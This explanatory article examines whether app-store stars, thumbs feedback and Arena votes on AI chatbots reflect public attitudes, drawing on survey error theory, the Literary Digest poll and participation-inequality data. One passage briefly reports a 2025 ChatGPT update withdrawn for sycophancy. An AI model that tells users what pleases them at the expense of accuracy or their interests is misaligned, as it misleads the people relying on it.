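# Self-selected online ratings as a measure of public attitudes to AI systems

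## What ratings of AI systems record and whose views they could represent

People who use an AI chatbot can usually rate it by giving its app one to five stars, writing a review, or clicking a thumb beside a reply. Some websites also let them pick the better of two replies. The ratings are then combined into one figure, such as an average of 4.7 stars. A high average doesn't necessarily show that the public thinks well of the chatbot, because it includes only people who chose to rate it.

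Whether online ratings of an AI system are good evidence of public attitudes depends on who gave them and what they were rating. These ratings are self-selected, meaning that each comes from someone who chose to give it. In an opinion survey, the researcher instead draws people at random from a list and asks them, and so knows whom the sample represents and how many refused. Survey researchers also name a target population, the people whose views the figure should describe. For a chatbot, that could be all adults or all users of the product, and a figure that describes users well can still describe adults badly.

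### The kinds of rating

App-store stars are the most visible ratings of AI systems. Under the rules in Apple's *About Ratings and Reviews*, only people who downloaded an app through the App Store can rate it there, so someone who uses the same chatbot only in a web browser cannot. The stars apply to the whole app. Google's guide for developers, *View and analyze your app's ratings and reviews*, lists the topics into which Google sorts review text, including sign-up trouble, battery use and crashes. A one-star rating for a chatbot app may therefore have nothing to do with the quality of its answers.

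Google gives more weight to recent ratings when calculating an app's displayed score. In *Making Ratings and Reviews better for users and developers*, Grinsted, Lin and Koh (2021) announced that phone users would see only ratings from their own country, so the same app can have different scores in Japan and France. Apple's *Ratings, reviews, and responses* describes a separate score for each territory, which the developer may reset when releasing a new version. It also advises developers to ask for a rating when users are most likely to feel satisfied, which presumably raises the score. Anyone can see the score, but on Google Play only the developer gets the breakdown by country, language and device. The average excludes people who use the app but never rate it.

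People who can give a star rating can also add a written review. According to Google's *Ratings & Review on the Play Store*, a public review appears with the reviewer's name and picture, and the developer also sees the reviewer's country, language and device. The same page forbids "political or social commentary" and anything else irrelevant to the experience under review, so people are not supposed to use reviews to say, for example, that chatbots are bad for schools.

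Thumbs feedback, the optional thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a chatbot's reply, is much narrower. Only a user who has received a reply can give it, and the public normally doesn't see it. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the entire conversation may be used for training once a user clicks a thumb, even if that user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, which covers the company's commercial products, says that Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and detaches the user's identity before using it. It adds that an organisation can switch off the buttons for its members, who then can't rate replies this way. The usual summary is the thumbs-up share, which is thumbs-up clicks divided by all thumbs clicks and so excludes unrated replies.

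Emoji reactions resemble thumbs ratings but can be scored differently. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) used the heart that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a reply by pressing and holding it. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one. To train a model that predicts which replies people will love, the researchers labelled a reply with a heart 1 and a reply without one 0, so an unrated reply counted the same as a disliked one. Suppose that out of 1,000 replies nine get a thumbs-up, one gets a thumbs-down and 990 get nothing. The thumbs-up share of rated replies is 90%, while Meta's method of scoring hearts would give 0.9%, and neither figure measures what users thought of the 990 unrated replies.

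The last kind is a vote between two anonymous replies. The best-known site is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where a visitor writes a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed AI models. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, describe the four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site names the models after the vote. Anyone may take part, and Arena's *FAQ* invites people to vote as often as they like. Arena publishes the rankings and part of the data, but gives the makers of unreleased models their results privately, as its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* sets out. Little is known about the voters. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) used part of a release of about 136,000 Arena votes and had only the language of the prompt as a clue to what group a voter belonged to. Sadeghi, Crisan and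 Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer science researchers about such rankings and recommended that the sites publish voter demographics.

These votes also have a limit built into the mathematics. Arena turns them into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for paired comparisons. In its usual form, if two models have scores a and b, the chance that the first beats the second is

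exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)).

Adding the same amount to both models' scores does not change the predicted chance that voters prefer one to the other. The scores therefore measure differences between models, not how much people like any of them. A public that loved every chatbot might produce the same rankings as one that could barely stand them. The "both are bad" button does record an absolute judgment, but only of the pair the voter sees.

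Exchanges without a vote do not count towards a ranking of this kind. The French government runs a similar site, Compar:IA, whose data release contains 641,277 conversation turns and roughly 208,000 reactions. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of what makes replies win on that site, excluded ties, turns without a vote and material not in French, which left 137,293 votes.

### A reply, a product and a technology

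Thumbs, hearts and Arena votes apply to replies, and stars apply to a product. People giving these ratings are not asked about their attitudes to AI, meaning their views of the technology and its place in society, such as whether companies are developing it too fast or whether it belongs in classrooms.

A person's opinions of a reply, the product and AI in general can differ. Someone may find a reply useless and still like the product, or use the product happily every day and want much stricter laws on AI. Few people who give feedback even seem to want to comment on wider matters. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, of whom 152 had sent written comments through the feedback form. Most of those 152 wanted to help improve the system or report a fault. Concern about social or ethical issues was the least common of the listed motives.

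Whether people like a reply is also a weak guide to whether it was good for them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to the model behind ChatGPT and withdrew it within days for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it.

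Han and colleagues checked whether new users of Meta's chatbot were still active in their second week. A rise of ten percentage points in a user's first-day thumbs-up ratio was associated with 5% higher odds of staying active, and the same rise in the thumbs-down ratio with 7% lower odds. These modest correlations are what one would expect if ratings of replies carried some information about satisfaction with the product. They don't show users' attitudes to AI, since people who dislike the technology may keep using it because their job requires it.

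### From the public to the ratings

Only some members of the public use an AI system, only some of those users rate it, and the average is calculated from the ratings they leave. A hypothetical example shows how a person's view can be left out of that average.

Ruth, a school secretary, firmly believes that chatbots are harming pupils. As of January, she has never used one, so she has no way to rate one. She is a member of the public but falls in the coverage gap, the people in the target population who could not have submitted a rating because they do not use the product.

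In March the school buys a chatbot, and Ruth becomes a user when she starts drafting letters with it. She doesn't notice the thumbs under the replies at first, so the data include nothing from her. In June she becomes a rater by clicking thumbs-down under a letter with the wrong date. By then she has read 300 replies and rated one. A colleague who has also read 300 replies but rated every one counts 300 times as much as she does in the total. Because the total counts clicks rather than people, a thumbs-up share of 90% need not mean that 90% of users, or even of raters, were content.

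As for what Ruth thinks chatbots do to pupils, it has left no trace at any stage.

The response rate also depends on the unit, since it can mean the share of users who rate or the share of interactions that receive a rating. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a coding assistant called Cider Chat, found thumbs ratings on about 200 turns, or 0.6% of all turns. Those ratings came from about 120 conversations, or 2% of all conversations, so the rate per conversation was more than three times the rate per turn.

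### Three kinds of survey error

Coverage error arises when part of the target population cannot enter the data and differs from the part that can. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025, and that its early adopters were disproportionately male, though that gap had since narrowed a great deal. Even if every one of those users had rated ChatGPT that month, the ratings would have left out about nine in ten adults. This error mostly disappears when the aim is to learn only what users think.

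Either case still leaves nonresponse error, which arises when people who could have answered did not, and would have answered differently from those who did. Cooper and Zafiroglu asked the people in their survey who had not used ChatGPT's feedback features why not. The most common reason, given by about a third of the 78 who answered, was that they had not known the option existed. Daily users were somewhat more likely than others to click the thumbs buttons. The researchers recruited through AI forums and a paid research platform, and most respondents were young, so the survey cannot establish how common these patterns are, but it does show that people may leave no feedback for reasons unrelated to whether they are satisfied.

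Measurement error is the gap between what someone's answer records and what the analyst takes it to mean. It would remain even if everyone submitted ratings. Chen and colleagues found a clear case in 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period and, for the same pair, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose within the same voters, so changes in who voted cannot fully explain the increase. In 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. The voters had become harder to please, and an analyst who took the rising share of bad verdicts as a measure of the models would wrongly conclude that they were getting worse. The same numbers might be quite accurate as a measure of how satisfied people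 were.

### The *Literary Digest* poll

The classic warning about large self-selected samples is the *Literary Digest* poll of the 1936 American presidential election. The weekly magazine, which had a good record of predicting elections, posted about 10 million mock ballots and got nearly 2.4 million back. From these it forecast that the Republican, Alf Landon, would beat President Franklin Roosevelt by 54% to 41%, but Roosevelt won with 61%.

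Textbooks usually blame the failure of the 1936 *Literary Digest* poll on its mailing list. The magazine took most of its names from telephone directories and car registers, and during the Depression the owners of telephones and cars were better off than most and supposedly Republican. Lusinchi (2012), in *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, tested this explanation against a Gallup survey from May 1937 that asked people whether they had received a *Digest* ballot, whether they had returned it and how they had voted. He reweighted the answers to match the *Digest* poll's known response rate and result.

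Counting only votes for the two main candidates, Roosevelt won 62.5% of the electorate. Among everyone on the mailing list, Lusinchi estimates, he had 56.6%. Among those who sent the ballot back he had 42.9%. The total error of 19.6 points thus splits in two:

- 62.5 − 56.6 = 5.9 points from the list, which is coverage error;
- 56.6 − 42.9 = 13.7 points from the unreturned ballots, which is nonresponse error.

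The magazine would have predicted the right winner if everyone on its list had replied, even though the list leaned Republican. Nearly a third of Landon's supporters on the list returned their ballots, compared with about a fifth of Roosevelt's. Lusinchi attributes the difference to people who were angry about Roosevelt's New Deal and used the poll to say so.

The exact split is uncertain because it rests on 764 people recalling months later whether they had returned a postcard, and 64% of them said they had when the true rate was 24%. Lusinchi also had to assume that the correction he calculated for people who replied would hold for those who had not. The political scientist Peverill Squire had earlier used the same survey, without reweighting, and attributed 11 points to the list and 7 to nonresponse. But he too found that the poll would have pointed to Roosevelt if everyone had replied.

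This calculation was possible because Gallup's interviewers had found people who received a ballot and threw it away. A chatbot's operator has records of the users who never clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, but not of what they thought. Outsiders who see a published average usually have no records of these users or their opinions.

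## How few users rate, and how much the most active contribute

On most websites, most users never post or rate anything, and a small minority produces most of the content. This pattern, known as participation inequality, leaves most users out of an average rating and can give a handful of the others a very large weight in it.

### The 1% rule

The best-known summary of the pattern is the 1% rule, which the marketing bloggers Ben McConnell and Jackie Huba named in May 2006. Front Porch Forum's *1% Rule does not apply here…* (2007) reproduces their evidence. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's founder, had reportedly told a library group that 0.7% of users made half of all edits, and that 1.8% had written more than 72% of the articles. Bradley Horowitz of Yahoo had reported that about 1% of Yahoo's users started a discussion group. McConnell and Huba concluded that roughly 1% of a site's visitors will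 create content.

In October 2006 Jakob Nielsen, a web usability consultant, popularised the 90-9-1 version, in which 90% of users only read, 9% contribute a little and 1% contribute most of the content. Nielsen (2006), in *Participation Inequality*, also warned companies about using web postings as customer feedback, because he thought the active 1% "almost certainly differ from the 90% you never hear from".

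Both versions are rules of thumb, and some communities differ greatly from them. Front Porch Forum, which runs online forums for neighbours, found that 90% of the neighbourhood had subscribed to its flagship forum and half had posted.

The rule also combines two different quantities. Horowitz's figure for Yahoo is a response rate among users, while Wales's figures for Wikipedia mainly concern concentration, or how unevenly contributions are spread among contributors. If 1% of an app's users rate it once each, the response rate is low but the ratings aren't concentrated, because every rater counts equally. Ratings can also be concentrated when the response rate is high, as when everyone in an office rates its chatbot at least once but three enthusiasts supply half the ratings.

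### Measured distributions

The most direct test of the rule is *The 1% Rule in Four Digital Health Social Networks* (van Mierlo, 2014), which counted 578,349 posts by the 63,990 registered members of four support forums for problem drinking, depression, panic disorder and quitting smoking. Van Mierlo ranked each forum's members by number of posts. The top 1% wrote 73.6% of all posts, the next 9% wrote 24.7% and the remaining 90% wrote 1.7%. The top 1%'s share ranged from 59% on the drinking forum to 75% on the smoking forum.

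Van Mierlo took this as confirmation of the rule, though he had chosen the cut-offs of 1%, 9% and 90% himself. Of the registered members, 19.4% posted at least once, far more than 1%. People could read the forums without registering, so the response rate among all readers was lower. Posting was concentrated in a small group. The 641 people in the top 1% made up about 5% of those who posted, and they wrote nearly three quarters of the posts.

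The share of users who contribute varies a good deal with the setting. *Understanding the Engagement and Interaction of Superusers and Regular Users* found that 30–40% of registered users posted at least once in two British online communities for people with respiratory conditions. Shoppers seem much less likely to contribute. Nautilus' *One Percenters Control Online Reviews* reports that Duncan Simester, a management professor at MIT, found that about 1.5% of a clothing retailer's customers wrote reviews. This is presumably because people join a support forum partly to talk, whereas shoppers can get what they want without writing a review.

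The best figures on how unevenly contributions are spread among contributors come from studies that leave out silent users. Vuorio and Horne (2023), in *A lurking bias*, analysed 49 million comments that 2.5 million people posted on Reddit in January 2015. The top 1% of commenters wrote 25% of the comments and the top 10% wrote 68%, while 27% of commenters wrote only one. The top 1% had a much smaller share than on van Mierlo's forums.

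Some of the most carefully sampled figures come from Twitter. For *Sizing Up Twitter Users*, Wojcik and Hughes (2019) obtained the account names of 2,791 adult American Twitter users from a randomly recruited panel. The most active 10% produced 80% of the tweets. The median user tweeted twice a month, compared with 138 times for the median user in the top 10%. Pew Research Center's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* covers 917 public accounts over three months of 2021. The most active 25% produced 97% of the tweets, and the median user in the other 75% tweeted zero times a month.

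These numbers describe posts, comments and tweets, which take more effort than tapping a star or thumb icon. They show that extreme inequality in contributions is common online, but not how chatbot ratings are distributed among users.

### Limits on repeat ratings

An app store that allows one current rating per account largely prevents a few users from contributing most of the ratings. Someone who uses a chatbot app forty times a day has the same weight in the average as someone who opens it once a month, unless the heavy user has several accounts. The limit doesn't fix a low response rate, however, and a million ratings can still come from 2% of an app's users.

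Cittadino and Steinhäuser (2025), in *Online reviews in primary care*, collected 9,307 Google reviews of 1,854 German general practices. The reviews came from 8,939 people, only 326 of whom had reviewed more than one practice. No single reviewer could dominate the results, but they still exclude patients who wrote no reviews.

Thumbs feedback sets no minimum on how many users rate and no maximum on how much the most active contribute. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), a study at the online marketplace eBay, found that most participants did not expect to be able to rate the same AI output more than once with the same thumb. Such a limit would apply per output, so a person who receives 5,000 replies could still submit 5,000 ratings.

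### Published rates for AI feedback

Researchers have published response rates for several AI systems besides Meta's chatbot and Cider Chat, though they count different things. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counted dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a large Chinese assistant. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) covers Asta, a set of tools that write reports on the scientific literature. In *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?*, Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2026) gave university students automated comments on their English essays, each with like and dislike buttons beside it.

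| System | What the rate measures | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Messages with a heart | About 0.1% | Han and colleagues |
| Chinese assistant | Dislikes per session | 0.16% | Hong and colleagues |
| Cider Chat | Turns with either thumb | 0.6% | *Reading Between the Lines* |
| Asta | Reports with either thumb | Under 2% | *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* |
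| Essay comments | Viewed comments with a like or dislike | About 3% | Coyne and colleagues |

These rates are not a sound basis for ranking the products, because they count different kinds of ratings from different kinds of users. Of the two lowest figures, one counts only hearts, which express approval, and the other only dislikes, while a pair of thumbs would record both approval and disapproval. The Chinese assistant's users had volunteered their logs for research, and the Cider Chat sample included only people who had made more than ten requests. In every case, at least 97% of the replies, reports or comments got no rating of the kind counted.

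The absence of a dislike is weak evidence that a user was satisfied. In the sessions that Hong and colleagues examined, users gave 65 dislikes but typed complaints to the assistant in 199 cases. Ratings also come disproportionately from certain kinds of conversation. Han and colleagues observed that hearts clustered in recommendations, personal writing and what they call "AI bonding", and that people often sent one to end a conversation warmly. Someone who asks the same chatbot for help with a tax form may be just as satisfied but not send a heart.

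Coyne and colleagues also counted how many people gave ratings, which few studies of AI feedback do. Of 1,899 students, 259 (14%) gave a rating. They made up about 27% of the students who opened the feedback page, although only 3% of the comments viewed got a rating. Most of the 259 rated once. Ten heavy raters gave a median of 18.5 ratings, and if their mean was close to that, they supplied nearly a third of the 597 ratings. About 92% of all ratings were likes.

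The public usually gets only limited rating data for the big commercial chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, gives a thumbs-up share of 75.7% for October 2024 and 73.4% for November, each from a sample of 42,857 rated interactions. The researchers describe the users who rate as a self-selected subset and advise against comparing these data directly with general traffic. Without the number of conversations and the number of raters, outsiders can't calculate the response rate or how much the most active raters contribute.

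### Averages per click and per person

A small example shows what concentration can do to an average. Suppose 100 people rate a chatbot's replies. Ten heavy raters give 91 ratings each and the other 90 people give one each, which makes 1,000 ratings. The heavy raters are positive 90% of the time and the rest are positive 60% of the time. The average per click is

(910 × 0.9 + 90 × 0.6) / 1,000 ≈ 87%.

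If each person counts once, the average is

(10 × 0.9 + 90 × 0.6) / 100 = 63%.

Both calculations are correct. The 87% is the share of clicks that were positive, which is how the thumbs-up share is usually calculated. A company may reasonably care about this figure, since heavy users see a large part of what its chatbot produces. But the 63% is the better measure of what the raters think.

The average per click is also less precise than 1,000 ratings would suggest. The survey statistician Leslie Kish devised a formula for the effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would give an equally accurate estimate. If rater i has weight wᵢ, then

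effective sample size = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ².

An average per click weights each person by the number of ratings they gave. In the example, 10 people gave 91 ratings each and 90 people gave one each, so the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 10 × 91² + 90 × 1² = 82,900. The effective sample size is 1,000² / 82,900, or about 12. A poll of 12 people has a margin of error of up to 28 percentage points either way, compared with 3 points for a poll of 1,000. Counting each person once would raise the effective sample size to 100.

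Applying the same arithmetic to Van Mierlo's totals for his three groups gives an effective sample size of at most about 1,200, although 12,409 people had posted. The true effective size must be lower, because members within each group also differed in how much they wrote.

Used this way, Kish's formula treats a person's 91 ratings as one opinion repeated 91 times. This is sensible for measuring what people think of the chatbot. For judging the replies themselves, it understates the information in the ratings, since 91 ratings of 91 different replies tell us more than one rating would. The formula also accounts only for uneven weights, not for how raters differ from people who never rate, so even an effective sample size of 100 would not make the raters as good as 100 people drawn at random.

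### Whether frequent raters think differently

The gap between the two averages depends on how activity and opinion vary together. If nᵢ is the number of ratings that person i gives and yᵢ is the share of them that are positive, then

average per click − average per person = covariance(n, y) / mean(n).

In the example, dividing the covariance of 2.43 by the mean of 10 ratings per person gives 0.243, the 24-point gap between the two averages. If the heavy raters had been positive 60% of the time like everyone else, the covariance would have been zero and both averages 60%. The effective sample size would still have been 12, because concentration alone makes an average noisy but doesn't raise or lower it systematically.

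Wojcik and Hughes found that the most active Twitter users often differed little from other users on political questions, although Nielsen had assumed that they would differ. Among the top 10% of tweeters, 61% were Democrats or leaned that way, compared with 60% of other users, and in both groups 64% said that black people are treated less fairly than white people. The gap was wider on immigration, where 70% of the top group and 65% of the others said that newcomers strengthen American society. The top 10% wrote 80% of the tweets, so if every tweet counted as a vote for its author's view on immigration, the result would be about 69%, compared with 65.5% if every person had one vote. That is a modest error, 3.5 points, for such unequal voting.

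Attitudes to the product itself may be more closely tied to activity. In its later study, Pew Research Center found that heavy tweeters were about twice as likely as light ones to have experienced harassment on Twitter (24% against 11%), but less likely to see the tone of discussion there as a major problem. Perhaps people who dislike the tone tweet less. Similarly, the people who like a chatbot best may use it most and so have the most opportunities to rate it.

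Some research suggests that reviewers' activity is linked to their opinions. In Cittadino and Steinhäuser's German data, people who gave a practice five stars had written an average of 26 text reviews across Google Maps, compared with 14 for people who gave one star. This difference matters little for a single practice's score, because hardly anyone rates the same practice twice, but an average over everything these people had ever reviewed would give more weight to the more generous reviewers.

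Yu and Margolin (2021), in *The disproportion of crowd wisdom*, studied what frequent reviewers choose to review on the site Yelp, whose staff award an annual "elite" badge to selected contributors. They compared the 2017 restaurant reviews of 367 people who first earned the badge in 2018 with those of some 62,700 other users in six American cities. The future elites had written 9.1 reviews on average, compared with 2.0 for the others. They had also reviewed a wider variety of restaurants, which Yu and Margolin interpret as a way of seeking status. They had not favoured expensive restaurants before getting the badge, but afterwards they moved slightly towards them, compared with similar reviewers who had no badge.

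This affects which restaurants get enough reviews for a stable score. Half of the cheapest restaurants needed about eight years to collect 100 reviews, longer than most American restaurants survive. The future elites also gave higher ratings, averaging 4.10 stars against 3.66. But they wrote under 3% of the reviews in the sample, so the extra weight they get from counting by review instead of by person raises the overall average by only about a hundredth of a star.

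The link can also run the other way, or depend on what earlier reviewers have written. Vuorio and Horne found that less active Reddit users wrote more negatively than active ones in discussions that mentioned Islam, Muslims or Arabs around the *Charlie Hebdo* attack of January 2015. The difference looks small, because positive words made up 29–30% of the emotionally charged words they counted at every level of activity. Stockholm School of Economics' *Frequent or infrequent* describes research by Alexander Mafael and two colleagues, who found that frequent reviewers readily post opinions that contradict the majority, partly to show their expertise. Infrequent reviewers who disagree with the majority tend to keep quiet for fear of disapproval. Their reviews would then agree with the majority too often, whether it was favourable or not. This fear should matter less for thumbs feedback, which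 other users normally don't see.

Ten people who supply most of the ratings will bias the average only if their opinions differ from those of the other raters. The company that runs a chatbot could find out whether this is true of its own raters by calculating both groups' averages from its logs.

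## Which social groups are missing among reviewers and AI raters

A common objection to online ratings is that low-income and minority people seldom give them. This would be a demographic skew, a difference between raters and the target population in income, race, education, age, gender or language. American research fairly consistently finds a skew by income and education, but its findings on race and gender are mixed. A 2023 survey of ChatGPT users offers some clues about who gives feedback on AI systems, but it can't establish which groups are missing.

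A group can be scarce among raters because few of its members use the product or because few of its users rate it. When both are true, the gaps multiply. Suppose 60% of richer adults and 40% of poorer adults use a chatbot, and 3% of the richer users and 2% of the poorer users rate it. Then 1.8% of richer adults rate the chatbot, compared with 0.8% of poorer adults. Richer adults are 2.25 times as likely to be raters, although each gap alone is only a factor of 1.5.

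### Surveys of reviewers

Surveys can measure the second gap by asking internet users whether they rate things. Pew Research Center's *33 million American internet users have reviewed or rated someone or something* reports a national telephone survey of 1,399 internet users from the mid-2000s, in which 26% said they had rated a product, service or person online. The share was 33% in households with incomes above $75,000 and 22% in those below $30,000. It was 29% among men and 22% among women, and 30% among people aged 18 to 27 compared with 23% among baby boomers. Because everyone surveyed used the internet, lack of access can't fully explain the income gap. The gap was presumably wider among all adults, since poorer people were less likely to be online.

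By 2010 the gap between men and women seems to have closed. Pew Research Center's *Online Product Research* (2010) found that 24% of 3,001 American adults had posted comments or reviews about things they bought. The marketing blog Understanding Google My Business & Local Search described these reviewers as split roughly equally between men and women and across age groups, with "some tilt" towards people who were white, better educated and better paid. Pew's announcement gives racial figures only for looking up products online, which 66% of black, 76% of Hispanic and 81% of white internet users did. People who don't look up products online may be less likely to review them there, but these figures don't measure the racial mix of reviewers.

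Age mattered more in a later survey, which Pew Research Center conducted in November and December 2015 for *Online Shopping and E-Commerce*. In that survey, 71% of adults under 50 at least sometimes reviewed products they had bought, compared with 49% of those aged 50 and over. Age differences were only modest for reviews of restaurants and other services. The groups missing from reviews may therefore depend on what people are reviewing, so a finding about restaurants may not hold for chatbot apps.

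All three surveys count people, not reviews. If the frequent reviewers in a survey were mostly graduates, the reviews would be more skewed toward graduates than the survey's percentages show.

### Class and online content

In *The digital production gap*, the sociologist Jen Schradie (2011) studied a wider range of online activity. She compared the social class of American adults who did and did not produce content in ten ways, including running a website or blog, posting photos or videos, joining chats and newsgroups, and creating a social media profile. The data came from 16 national Pew surveys of 39,000 people between 2000 and 2008, according to a Spanish adaptation of the paper, *La brecha productiva* (2017). For each activity, Schradie used logistic regression to estimate how the chance of taking part varied with education.

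Schradie found that better-educated people were more likely to produce content even when she compared only people who were already online. She later wrote on a London School of Economics blog that people with a college education were often twice as likely to post. According to *New study finds elite viewpoints dominate online content* (2011), an announcement from the University of California, Berkeley, all ten activities showed a class divide. Education was also more strongly linked to producing content than to consuming it. A site's readers can therefore be fairly representative of the public even when its writers are not.

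The gap in blogging did not shrink as blogging spread. *Democracy and Digital Inequality*, a page from the University of California research centre CITRIS, summarises a follow-up in which Schradie used 13 national surveys from 2002 to 2008. The educational gap persisted among people who were online. The page also reports no relationship between class and race or ethnicity in accounting for the inequality, so a shortage of bloggers without degrees isn't evidence of an equal shortage of minority bloggers. Schradie's *The Gendered Digital Production Gap* found differences between men and women in five of six activities. Women were more likely to consume online content and men to produce it.

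The ten activities in Schradie's main study didn't include rating products. Blogging takes far more time and confidence than tapping a star, so the class gap could well be smaller among star raters. The data also end in 2008, before most Americans had a smartphone. Her results are good evidence that getting people online doesn't by itself make contributors representative, but we can't use them to estimate the skew in an app's ratings today.

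### Reviews and complaints by area

Review sites rarely publish their users' incomes or race, so researchers often compare places instead of people. On GreatSchools, an American website where parents review schools, schools with poorer pupils get fewer reviews. Among schools alike in size, location, test scores and racial mix, those where the share of pupils getting free or reduced-price lunches is about 26 percentage points higher have about 30% fewer reviews. Rural schools also get fewer reviews, while schools in neighbourhoods with many graduates get more. Unexpectedly, schools with a larger share of white pupils get fewer reviews when the other factors are held constant.

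These figures describe schools, not the parents who wrote the reviews. For example, two schools might each have 1,000 families, with 200 poor families at the first and 800 at the second, so that half of all the families are poor. Parents write 100 reviews of the first school and 50 of the second. If every family within a school is equally likely to write a review, poor families write 60 of the 150 reviews (20 at the first school and 40 at the second), or 40%. But the counts would be the same if better-off families had written all 150 reviews, or if poor families had. Inferring how individuals behave from figures for areas or institutions is known as the ecological fallacy. Restaurant reviews are even harder to interpret by neighbourhood, because many customers live elsewhere.

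A low count may also mean that people had little to report. Kontokosta and Hong (2021), in *Bias in smart city governance*, addressed this problem using complaints to the city government of Kansas City, Missouri. Like many North American cities, it runs a service called 311 for reporting potholes, missed rubbish collections and other non-emergency problems. People choose whether to complain, just as they choose whether to leave a rating. Complaints about roads were useful to study because the city had inspected the roads itself, scoring almost 30,000 stretches of street from 0 (in need of rebuilding) to 100 (newly paved).

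Kontokosta and Hong divided the city into squares 500 metres wide and estimated how many road complaints each should have produced:

expected complaints = u × (100 − S)/100 × L × H.

Here S is the average street score in the square, L the length of its streets, H its number of land parcels, and u the citywide average number of complaints per street mile per parcel. They then divided the actual number of complaints by the expected number to get a reporting rate. Suppose that two squares have the same street length, the same number of parcels and ten complaints each, but street scores of 80 and 50. The expected number of complaints is then 2.5 times as high for the second square. If the expected numbers are 8 and 20, the reporting rates are 1.25 and 0.5, so problems were under-reported only in the second square.

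The researchers classed 407 squares as under-reporting and 583 as over-reporting. The two groups differed greatly in income and race.

| Characteristic | Under-reporting areas | Over-reporting areas |
|---|---|---|
| White residents | 34% | 80% |
| Black residents | 55% | 11% |
| Hispanic residents | 12% | 6% |
| Households in poverty | 26% | 8% |
| Median income | $35,626 | $76,768 |
| Satisfaction with street maintenance, out of 5 | 2.15 | 2.91 |

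The satisfaction scores come from a separate survey, for which the city randomly sampled residents. People in the under-reporting areas had worse roads and were less satisfied with them, but complained less than the formula predicted. Measuring discontent by the number of complaints would therefore have underestimated it in the poorer areas.

The size of the gap is less certain. The city scored its streets in 2018, after the complaints of 2014 to 2017. If complaints led to repairs, areas that complained a lot would have had better roads by 2018, which would lower their expected number of complaints and make them seem to over-report. The formula also counts parcels instead of people, and the under-reporting squares had far more vacant parcels (an average of 23, compared with 5), which had no residents to complain. Neither problem explains why the less satisfied areas did not complain more.

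Complaints about the condition of property made up a larger share of the total in poorer areas, while complaints about roads and other infrastructure made up a smaller share. Kontokosta and Hong think people with several problems report the most serious first. Because these figures are shares of each area's complaints, they don't show that poorer areas made more property complaints per person.

Earlier studies of contact with city governments also reached different conclusions about who complains. Kontokosta and Hong cite studies of Detroit and Houston (1980) and Kansas City (1984) in which residents of poorer or worse-housed areas contacted the city more. A 2014 study by Cavallo, Lynch and Scull instead found fewer reports of road problems in New York from lower-income, elderly, female, black and Hispanic residents. Like the school figures, it compared areas. Most of the earlier studies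 lacked an independent measure of local conditions, so they could not separate a greater need to complain from a greater willingness to do so.

For complaints, the area is at least a reasonable guide to where the complainant lives. In research on Boston's 311 service that Kontokosta and Hong also cite, more than 80% of registered users reported problems within 150 metres of their homes. But when few complaints come from a mixed neighbourhood, it is still unclear which residents didn't complain.

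### Customers of a clothing rental company

Company records can show who used a product but did not review it. *One Size Fits All?*, a working paper, used such records to study body size at an American company that rents clothes to subscribers for a monthly fee. The company knows every subscriber's size. It requires a star rating after each rental, but written reviews and photos are optional. The data cover 343,821 rentals by 11,445 active customers in 2021 and 2022.

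Customers above American size 12, whom the researchers class as plus-size, made 21% of the rentals. Of the rentals used to analyse posting, 37% led to a written review and 3% to a photo. Before adjustment, each size group's share of written reviews was close to its share of rentals, and plus-size customers were noticeably under-represented only in photos. When the researchers compared rentals of the same item in the same season and adjusted for the customer's age, length of membership and other factors, plus-size customers were three percentage points less likely to write a review and one percentage point less likely to post a photo.

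If those differences applied evenly, plus-size customers, who made 21% of the rentals, would supply just under 20% of the written reviews and about 15% of the photos. The skew is larger for photos because so few customers post any that a gap of one percentage point removes about a third of the photos plus-size customers would otherwise have contributed. Plus-size customers rented an item more often after one of them had posted a photo of it, which suggests that the missing photos would have been useful to other plus-size customers.

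In April 2023 the company began to show reviewers' names, which it had previously hidden, and let other subscribers look up a reviewer's rental history. The chance that a rental led to a photo then fell by 1.3 percentage points among customers who were not plus-size, and by 0.8 points more among plus-size customers. Written reviews hardly changed. Because the new policy applied to everyone at once, something else might have caused the general fall. But the extra fall among plus-size customers fits the researchers' explanation that people who face stigma about their bodies have more to lose from being identifiable.

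The study covers body size rather than income or race, at one company whose customers are mostly professional women. However, it clearly separates use from reviewing. It shows that a group can rent as much as anyone else and still be underrepresented among contributors, and that the size of the shortfall depends on what the company asks people to contribute. Compulsory star ratings include everyone who follows the rule. A private thumbs-up shouldn't raise the same fear of exposure as a photo, although some users may worry about sharing a sensitive conversation with the AI company.

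### Proposed causes

Access is the most familiar explanation for the class gap in online content. Schradie found that how often people went online, and from how many places, accounted for part of the link between education and posting. A person who depends on a library computer has less opportunity to write a review than someone with a laptop at home and another at work. Skill matters too, and people usually gain it by spending time online. Schradie also cites the sociologist Laura Robinson, who argued that people with limited access learn to use the internet for necessities and so are less in the habit of using it playfully or creatively. They would have less reason to spend their limited time online reviewing products.

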